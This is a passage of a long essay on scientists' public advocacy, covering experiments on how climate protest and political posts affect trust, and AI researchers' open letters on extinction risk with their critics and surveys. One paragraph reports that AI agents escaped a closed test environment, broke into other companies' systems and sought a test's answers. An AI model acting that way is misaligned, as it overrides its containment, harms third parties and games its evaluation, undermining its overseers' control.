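Civil disobedience by scientists became more organised in the years after James Hansen's arrests. Mike Lynch-White and Tim Hewlett founded Scientist Rebellion, an international group that breaks the law peacefully to demand faster action on the climate. According to Earth Hero, the two men painted the entrance of the Royal Society's headquarters in London in the group's first protest. New Internationalist reported that in April 2022 more than 1,000 scientists in 25 countries protested under the group's name at government offices, companies and banks. Members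 often wear white lab coats so passers-by can see that the people blocking the street are scientists.

Rose Abramoff, a climate scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, took part that month. It was her first act of civil disobedience, and she stressed in Scientific American that she was acting for herself and not the laboratory. Some of the climate scientists Messling and colleagues interviewed had tried to make the same distinction and found that audiences ignored it.

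In *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action* (2022), Capstick, Thierry and colleagues argue that civil disobedience is now a last resort for scientists, who have tried other means for decades while emissions kept rising. They also argue that people attach more meaning to actions that involve personal sacrifice, so a scientist who risks arrest shows that she believes her own results in a way that a paper cannot. All six authors declared that they had taken part in groups that carry out civil disobedience.

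How much people can learn about a scientist's beliefs from her arrest depends on how many scientists with other beliefs would also risk arrest. Suppose 5% of scientists who believe that disaster is close would risk it, but only 1% of those who don't believe this. Someone who hears that a scientist was arrested should then multiply the odds that she believes disaster is close by five. But if he thinks scientists get arrested because of their politics, regardless of what they believe about the evidence, he should treat the two percentages as equal, and he learns nothing about her beliefs from the arrest. Even if only scientists who believed that disaster was close would risk arrest, they could still be wrong.

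Capstick and colleagues respond to the worry about credibility by saying that studies have found no harm from advocacy. The best-known experiment at the time did find no harm, but its fictional scientist had only promoted an interview on Facebook, and nobody had yet tested the effect of a scientist being arrested.

### Dr Fraser at the oil protest

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025), by Fabian Dablander, Maien Sachisthal and Adam Aron, describes an experiment about scientists who protest. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. In October 2024, 2,856 Americans read a newspaper article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. There were three versions of each article. In the first, all the protesters were ordinary citizens. In the second,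 an environmental scientist called Dr Alex Fraser endorsed the protest but didn't take part. In the third, Fraser joined it.

The researchers measured their evidence with *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For trust in environmental scientists generally, the factor was 38 in favour of Fraser's involvement making no difference. For trust in Fraser himself, it was only 1.85 in favour of no difference between joining and endorsing. A reader who began with even odds would end up

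38 ÷ (38 + 1) ≈ 97% sure of no effect on the field, and

1.85 ÷ (1.85 + 1) ≈ 65% sure of no effect on Fraser.

Readers trusted Fraser slightly more, if anything, when he joined, even though the second figure could be read as a warning. With about 950 readers in each group, the margin of error on the effect size is roughly 0.09, so joining is unlikely to have reduced their trust much. It is unclear whether joining raised trust slightly or had no effect.

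Fraser's presence didn't help the protest either. Readers were no more opposed to new drilling when he took part, and no more supportive of the activists. Each reader could also promise a climate group part of a $100 prize they had a chance of winning, and his involvement made no difference to how much they promised. Readers supported the activists more when the protest was a legal march than when it was civil disobedience, which they considered far more radical, but the form of protest made little difference to their views on drilling.

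Republicans trusted Fraser less than Democrats did in every version, and his joining the protest did not noticeably widen that gap.

Many readers may have overlooked Fraser, though. When asked to describe briefly how the article portrayed the protest, only 29% of those who had read about him mentioned a scientist. Every version also included a paragraph on what scientists say about limiting warming, so even the citizens' protest seemed to have scientists' support.

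The larger limitation is that the experiment had no version in which Fraser just did his research. It compared a scientist who joins an illegal protest with one who endorses it, and both have taken a side. If taking a side reduced trust in him, it would have done so in both versions, and the comparison could not detect it.

### The arrested scientist and the teacher

Lukas Thürmer and three colleagues compared neutral and activist scientists in two experiments for *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (2026). In July 2024 they showed 491 Americans profiles of two environmental scientists. One described sharing findings "as a neutral expert" through articles and television interviews. The other was a self-described climate activist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians.

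Readers rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, an effect size of 0.15. They also found the activist slightly more hypocritical (0.10). They considered both equally moral and friendly, and agreed with both about equally. These differences are small, and the rallies may not explain all of them, because the activist also said there was no strong divide between the research and the activism, and a scientist could attend rallies while keeping the two separate.

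The second experiment, in September 2025, used a more dramatic example of activism. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 636 Americans. One scientist was an activist who organised street protests outside company offices and whom police had recently arrested for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or gas to a port. The other scientist taught students and had organised a lecture series. Higher numbers mean more of the quality named.

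| | Arrested scientist | Teaching scientist | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 5.07 | 6.07 | 0.67 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 2.49 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| Concern for the environment (1–7) | 5.96 | 6.19 | 0.19 |
| Reader's intention to act (0–10) | 6.31 | 6.99 | 0.23 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |

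The arrested scientist's loss of credibility was about twice as large, in effect size, as Dr Wilson's for recommending compulsory flu shots. Trust in the field also fell, which is the clearest experimental evidence so far of the spillover that Tamsin Edwards feared. Readers still rated the arrested scientist well above the middle of the scale, so they thought less of the scientist but did not reject the findings.

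Readers thought the arrested scientist cared slightly less about the environment than the one who gave lectures. If an arrest signals sincerity, as Capstick and colleagues argue, readers should have thought the arrested scientist cared more.

Readers who trusted science less, did less for the environment or leaned further to the right reacted more strongly. The arrested scientist's credibility fell by 1.8 points among readers who did not consider themselves activists and by 0.8 among those who did. The non-activists' trust in the field fell from 5.32 to 4.76, while the activists' barely changed. Both groups rated the scientist as less credible, so this is different from polarization. The loss of credibility was significant among all political groups except the far left.

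### Where the two studies really conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears because the studies made different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues compared scientists who endorsed a protest with scientists who joined one. Thürmer and colleagues compared a scientist who taught with one who was arrested, so their comparison also includes the effect of taking a side. Both results are right if scientists lose trust mainly by siding with protesters and lose little more by joining them.

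In a 2024 experiment by R. S. Friedman, students read an article about climate change weakening the world's winds, in versions that described the scientist differently. Students who read that the scientist had committed civil disobedience saw a greater risk to humanity, with an effect size of about 0.35, and found the scientist no less credible. This is the best experimental support for the idea that an arrest signals urgency. However, the students leaned left, and few were Republicans.

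Later papers describe Friedman's comparison inconsistently. Dablander and colleagues write at one point that the comparison scientist simply urged people to act, and at another mention advocacy or teaching. Thürmer's team mentions a scientist who was "just teaching" but later says that Friedman's experiment had no version without activism. These descriptions could all be right if every scientist in the experiment, including the teacher, urged the public to act. In that case, Friedman measured the added effect of an arrest for a scientist who was already campaigning, which is close to what Dablander measured.

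Thürmer and colleagues adapted Friedman's description of the arrest and used the same credibility questions. Their readers rated the arrested scientist's credibility at 6.71, compared with 6.11 from Friedman's students. The two groups reacted to the arrest in roughly the same way, so the newer study shows a large loss of credibility only because it added a scientist who did not campaign, whom readers rated at 8.15.

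That 8.15 may be slightly inflated. The teacher openly answers anyone's questions with "evidence-based information", while the activist's profile mentions no similar help. Only the activist urges people to take "drastic action". Some of the gap may therefore be due to the teacher's helpfulness or the tone of the activist's advice. A version in which the arrested scientist also teaches and answers questions would show how much of the gap is due to the protests.

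Each reader also rated both scientists, and seeing a teacher next to someone who blocks trains may have exaggerated the difference. If so, the gap should be wider among second ratings, which readers made after seeing both profiles, than among first ratings. The paper reports that the effects did not depend significantly on "completion time". If that means whether a profile came first or second, the contrast added little to the gap. The data are public, so anyone can check by analysing only the first ratings.

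The results for the field are harder to reconcile, because here Dablander and colleagues did have a proper comparison. Readers of the citizens' version also rated environmental scientists in general, and they trusted them about as much as readers whose version included Fraser did. With groups that large, a loss of 0.25 should have been easy to detect. But readers in the two studies rated different groups of scientists. Thürmer's readers had just read a profile of one activist scientist, and they rated only scientists who work on the same narrow topic, such as how consumer products affect emissions. Dablander's readers rated all environmental scientists after a news story in which the scientist was a minor character. An arrest may reduce trust in close colleagues among people who notice it, without measurably changing trust in a whole discipline when people read about it in the news.

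Both experiments took place in the United States, where trust in science is unusually partisan. Dablander and colleagues cite a multi-country study which found that activism by scientists raised the credibility of science in some countries and did not lower it in any.

### The March for Science

In April 2017, people joined the March for Science in Washington and some 600 other places. The march was legal and did not campaign for any one policy, but it came three months after Donald Trump became president, and many people saw it as a protest against him. Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed the same people three days before the march and two days after it. Liberals came to view scientists more favourably and conservatives less favourably, but neither group's attitude to scientific research changed much.

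Interviewing the same people twice was an advantage over the surveys about the 2009 emails, and little else could have changed their minds about scientists in the five days between interviews. But the sample was only about 350 people, as Motta mentions in Scientific American. Everyone could have heard about the march, so there was no comparison group of people who hadn't. A survey two days after the march also can't show whether the change lasted.

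This is polarization in the strict sense, and a poll that reported only the average might not have shown it. Conservatives seem to have come to see scientists as political opponents without thinking less of their findings. The march did little harm to trust in the science, which was what Edwards had worried about.

In a May 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of Americans thought the marches would encourage scientists to be more active in public affairs. Among Democrats and people who leaned Democratic, the figure was 73%.

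### *Nature* endorses Joe Biden

The journal *Nature* went further than the marchers when it endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how voters reacted. About 2,000 voters read the endorsement and another 2,000 served as controls, according to Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023).

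Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and they trusted scientists in general less too. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, by Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, describes the fall in trust in American scientists as considerably smaller than the fall in trust in the journal. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, so the endorsement widened the gap between the two sides almost entirely by lowering Trump supporters' trust, whereas after the march attitudes had moved in both directions.

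Zhang also measured behavior, whereas most other experiments on this subject only collect ratings, which have no consequences for participants. When participants could request articles from *Nature* on how well the COVID vaccines worked, far fewer Trump supporters did so if they had seen the endorsement. They passed up health information during a pandemic because of its source.

There was almost no sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of Biden or Trump. However, it came from a journal rather than an individual scientist, and half the country could see it as opposition to their candidate. A scientist who supports a carbon tax and never mentions a party would probably lose less trust.

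### Scientists' political posts

Individual scientists reveal their politics more casually, on social media. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), published by a research centre at the University of Warwick, examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics between 2016 and 2022. It found that 44% of the academics had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary users.

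The researchers then asked 1,704 Americans to each rate five invented scientists, whose gender, field, seniority and university varied at random. Each profile had a short biography and a real tweet, which together signalled that the scientist was neutral or a moderate or strong supporter of one party. The table shows how credible respondents found each type of scientist compared with the neutral one.

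| Scientist's politics | All readers | Democratic readers | Republican readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The first column seems to settle the matter, because the neutral scientist scored highest and stronger views cost more. The other columns are less tidy. Democrats didn't mind a scientist who shared their politics, and Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican to a neutral scientist. The average loss for the strong Democrat comes almost entirely from one side. If 42% of readers marked this scientist down by 26% and the rest did not react, the average loss would be

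0.42 × 26% ≈ 11%.

Posting like a Democrat does a lot of harm to a scientist who advises both parties but almost none to one who mainly wants to reach Democrats.

The 39% loss for the strong Republican does not prove that Americans are harsher on right-wing scientists. Each political type had only one tweet, each on a different subject, so readers may have disliked what the Republican's tweet said. Alabrese and colleagues also showed 135 journalists three profiles with biographies but no tweets. The strong Republican's credibility was still 33% lower than the neutral scientist's, but 62% of these journalists were liberals, and conservative journalists were just as biased against the Democrat.

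Otherwise, the main result is fairly secure. It held up in a second sample of 2,000 people and was the same in every round, including the first, when readers had seen only one profile. This offers some reassurance about Thürmer's design, because it shows that people can rate a scientist who takes political sides lower even without a neutral one for comparison.

In another part of the study, the researchers showed readers economists who had tweeted about research on politically charged subjects. Republicans found them less credible when the research clashed with their own views, even if the economists gave no sign of which party they supported. This complicates the advice to stick to research, because a scientist can lose trust by raising a subject without recommending anything, as with Dr Wilson's warnings about marijuana.

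The team also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty for political posts than the experiment showed. Many said they hesitated to post political views, and most thought it more acceptable to comment within their own expertise. But readers found scientists no more credible when the tweet's topic matched their field, though the experiment was not designed to test expertise.

### Attention and pressure instead of approval

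Activists respond to most of these results by saying that a blockade is meant to get the subject into the news, bring in recruits and make it harder for politicians to do nothing, not to make the protesters popular. Thürmer and colleagues accept that disruption may work in this way even if it alienates part of the public, but their experiments did not test this.

Some evidence supports this view, but nearly all of it is about protest in general. Capstick and colleagues cite the IPCC, which concluded with high confidence that collective action linked to social movements has played a substantial part in pressing governments for new laws. They also cite an analysis of campaigns against fossil-fuel projects around the world, in which campaigns that used civil disobedience were more likely to succeed, even after accounting for other tactics. But campaigns choose their tactics, and a well-organised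 campaign may be better both at blocking a pipeline and at winning in court, so the blockade may not have caused its success.

Their British example is weaker. Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that uses civil disobedience, disrupted central London in 2019, and Parliament then supported a motion to declare a climate emergency. The motion called on the government to be more ambitious, but it was not a law that cuts emissions.

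The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes an "amplification effect", in which protest makes politicians more likely to act on what the public already wants. The fund pays for disruptive protests, so it has an interest in showing that they work. If protest works by amplifying public opinion, activists can be unpopular but still need most people to share their aims.

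Dablander and colleagues cite a study of German survey data in which concern about climate change rose after protests, whether or not the protesters had broken the law. In their own experiment, reading about civil disobedience made people like the activists less but did not increase their support for oil drilling, so people seem able to dislike a protest without changing their minds about its cause.

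None of this explains why the people blocking the road should be scientists. Capstick and colleagues say that scientists are valuable to social movements because the public trusts them. Anyone can block a train, so if scientists' particular contribution is that trust, they should care about losing it. Scientists might also attract more coverage, since reporters may find people in lab coats more interesting than the usual protesters. None of these experiments tested that, but researchers could do so by comparing coverage of similar protests with and without scientists.

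Arrests of scientists might even help colleagues who are not arrested. A 2024 study by Ostarek and others linked radical climate protests to greater public support for moderate environmental organisations. If the same holds within science, a researcher who writes newspaper articles supporting a carbon tax may look more reasonable after police arrest a colleague. Thürmer's result for trust in the field suggests the opposite, but the researchers did not ask separately about colleagues who give advice and colleagues who say nothing.

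## AI researchers' public statements on extinction risk

AI researchers who fear that their technology could cause human extinction have mostly signed joint statements, whereas the scientists in most of those experiments acted alone. Five such statements attracted wide attention between March 2023 and July 2026, and their demands vary greatly in scope. Critics have accused the signatories of advertising their own products, drawing attention away from the harm AI already does, and speaking for a field that does not share their fears.

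### The call for a pause

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. The letter also proposed longer-term policies, such as new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm caused by AI.

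The signatories wrote "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's earlier statement that it might be important "at some point" to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models.

Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. According to The Decoder, the signatories also included the AI professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The total later reached 31,810, but anyone could sign, so it doesn't measure how many AI researchers agreed with the letter. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted that the moratorium had still not happened two months after the letter.

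### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. He worked at Google and did not sign the pause letter. On 1 May 2023, he wrote on Twitter that he had left the company so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He denied leaving to criticise Google and said it had "acted very responsibly".

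He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but had recently come to believe they would soon be much more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). Two days after the news of his departure, he told a conference, "I'm sounding the alarm" (MIT Sloan).

Hinton told an interviewer that he could not speak freely about safety as long as Google paid him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. Hansen had left NASA for a similar reason. Leaving Google made it harder to accuse Hinton of promoting his employer. But he was 75, and a 30-year-old researcher would give up far more by making the same decision.

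### One sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed.

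The organisers said that researchers found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. An opinion is common knowledge when the people who hold it know that the others hold it too, and know that the others know. A researcher who worries about extinction but thinks her colleagues would laugh at her may speak up once she sees their names on a list. The list therefore addresses the fear of peers' reactions that climate scientists described to Messling and colleagues. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some people in the industry.

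The sentence recommends a priority but no policy, which makes it a very mild form of advocacy. Keeping it short made sense because people who disagree about licensing or a pause could all sign it, but a signature therefore does not show what the signatory wants governments to do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) claimed that the coalition was "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. The signatures show that the signatories believe this, but they cannot establish it.

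### From detailed measures to a prohibition

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made much more specific proposals in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. *Science* published the final version, by 25 researchers, on 20 May 2024. The researchers wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Developers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Regulators would give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development, protect whistleblowers and hold companies liable for harm they could have foreseen. The researchers also asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

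Some AI researchers wanted parts of AI law to take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress could then support the same law, because its strict parts would apply only if progress was fast. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* shows how far governments were from such a plan by comparing the American AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the $6.7 billion budget of the agency that regulates food and drugs.

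Bengio and colleagues argued that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. In the earlier calculation about when to issue a warning, this means a large *k*. But the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. An unnecessary audit wastes some money, while an unnecessary halt could delay new medicines by years, so a probability high enough to justify an audit may be too low to justify a halt.

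On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed the statement, and the institute now lists 134,015 signatures.

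The signatories made a clear demand but left the conditions for lifting it unclear. They did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how large a majority would count as public support. They also described the demand differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban.

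Many of the best-known signatories were not scientists. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama, and Prince Harry. Having famous names from both parties may protect researchers from the kind of partisan reaction that followed *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden, though nobody has tested this.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. Altman said afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

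A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), and by 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

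The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called their wording careful and slightly vague. Nolan also quoted a policy specialist who had spoken to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause. Yet ABC7 (2026) headlined its report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Reporters had similarly changed Hansen's comments on the 1988 drought.

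Some signatories helped blur the letter's meaning. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment beside the letter that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A reporter who read the comments could reasonably conclude that many signatories wanted more than the letter requested.

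### Self-interest and hype

Critics said from the start that company heads warn about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, told Popular Science that the one-sentence statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the company heads to people who shout "hold me back!" and called their warnings a form of bluffing.

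If the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were bluffing about extinction risk, they would likely have signed only the statements that would do their companies little harm. The table shows which statements they signed.

| Statement | Main request | The three company heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training the largest models for six months | None signed |
| One sentence, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | All signed |
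| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Licences, audits, liability and the power to halt development | None was an author |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | None signed at its launch |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Build tools that could slow development later | Amodei signed |

The pattern fits the accusation fairly well. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that a company head may sincerely fear extinction and still think a pause or a prohibition is the wrong remedy. Signing a statement that could hurt one's own business doesn't prove that someone is disinterested either. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have given companies that trailed OpenAI, such as Mostaque's, time to catch up.

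Goudarzi (2023) asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists why anyone would keep improving a technology they gravely fear. One reason is competition. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone earns 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each company earns more by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and earn 2, although both would prefer to slow down together and earn 3. In this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, a company head can sincerely ask for rules that bind everyone while continuing to build. The signatories of the July 2026 letter gave much the same reason when they wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

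A company that wanted rules to burden its smaller rivals could make the same request. A signature, like an arrest, is evidence of what someone believes only if people who don't believe it would be less likely to sign.

The accusation that the warnings are a bid for publicity fits the professors poorly. Bengio signed the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the call for a prohibition, and was the first author of the *Science* paper. Hinton gave up his job. The accusation also does not easily explain why Meta's leaders had not signed the one-sentence statement when it came out, since Meta would have gained from the same publicity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of the investment boom, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush to build more AI then led to the warnings.

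Academia and industry overlap somewhat, however. The *Science* paper disclosed that several of its authors advised, led or had founded companies. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan appeared on it as Berkeley professors. When they signed the employees' letter two years later, they were vice-presidents at Meta and Google, respectively.

A commercial motive would not make the warning false. Readers who suspect one have good reason to give the signatures less weight, but they still have to judge the arguments and evidence.

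### Distraction from present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, responded to the one-sentence statement by accusing "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract from their data theft, energy use and biased systems. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that, soon afterwards, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's "AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Unlike the charge of self-interest, this objection applies even if every signatory is sincere.

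Hendrycks replied that ignoring present harms would be reckless, and so would attending only to them. Bengio and colleagues wrote that addressing present and future risks was "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions. Some of their proposals would address both. For example, a law making companies liable for foreseeable harm would help people wrongly refused loans by a biased system and discourage companies from releasing dangerous models. The pause letter's signatories had also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and cited a well-known paper by Bender and others on the dangers of language models.

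Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group read five headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, each with a short introduction. The second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

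Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms (from 1 to 5), how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be (both from 1 to 10). The table shows the average effect of the catastrophic headlines. The researchers had registered 69 predictions in advance, and an asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

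| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the warnings distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it was not quite significant after the correction (*p* = 0.051). It still deserves some attention because it is the largest in the table in magnitude. But the bigger third study found a small rise, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so a fall of more than 0.2 is unlikely. In every group, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

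The experiments give good evidence against one version of the objection, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money, so they cannot address both concerns as easily as a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Bender's complaint was partly about the public, but the harm she feared would come mostly from what regulators neglect. Researchers could test for this neglect by comparing how much time committees and funding agencies gave to bias and labour conditions before and after the 2023 statements.

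### Whether the signatories speak for their field

Two large surveys seem to give opposite answers on how seriously AI researchers take extinction risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, who had all recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Half put the probability of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from summer 2024. It asked what *one* thing worried respondents most about AI, and only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk.

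Both results can be true of the same people. A group of 100 researchers might all think there is a 5% chance of extinction and be nearly certain that criminals will misuse AI. They would all answer 5% if a pollster asked for the probability of extinction, but they might all answer "criminals" if she asked for their greatest worry. One newspaper could then report that AI researchers see a serious chance of extinction, and another that none of them named it as their greatest worry.

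More than half of the researchers in the first survey thought that substantial or extreme concern was warranted about each of several other dangers, including false information and worsening inequality. However, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Each format also influences the answers. Asking about the probability of extinction prompts people to consider it, and anyone who thinks the question is meaningless can only skip it or make up a number. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the first survey because many questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. Some questions asked people to assume that someone will eventually build a machine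 better than humans at every task. Critics also pointed out that the organisation behind the survey had received money from funders who worry about extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that at least one survey should ask whether researchers share that concern.

Such numbers are unstable even within Grace and colleagues' own survey. The proportion of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. The researchers also asked when machines would outperform people. Respondents gave an even chance by 2047 when asked about every task, but by 2116 when asked about every occupation. Because a change of wording can move an estimate by almost 70 years, the 5% is only a rough indication of concern.

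An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but its results depend on how researchers sort the replies. O'Donovan and colleagues put "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will do what people want, in a separate category with 4.0% of answers. Adding this to existential risk gives up to 7.4%, slightly more than the 7.1% who named jobs. But combining malicious use (10.6%) with other misuse (9.9%) would give about 20%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story".

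Both samples may be unrepresentative of the field. About 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the first survey took part. O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 people and analysed responses from about 4% of them. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, and both surveys are now more than two years old. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may cause concern, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read about it.

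How well the signatories represent their colleagues therefore depends on the statement. The one-sentence text has reasonable support, because its signatories claimed only that reducing the risk of extinction should be *a* priority. By the earlier formula, a 5% chance of extinction justifies a precaution if missing the danger would be at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which is surely true when the precaution is modest. Grace and colleagues also found broad agreement that safety research deserves a higher priority, as the *Science* paper later demanded. But their respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so people who signed the pause letter or the call for a prohibition did not have similar support among their colleagues.

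### Effects on public concern and support for regulation

Polls give little sign that the statements made the public more worried. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, it cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that in later polls around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differed, which could hide a small change, but a large rise would probably have shown up.

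Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise people. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

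An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages, so they saw each message about three times. They found messages about jobs and children most compelling. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall and was among the two weakest for most groups.

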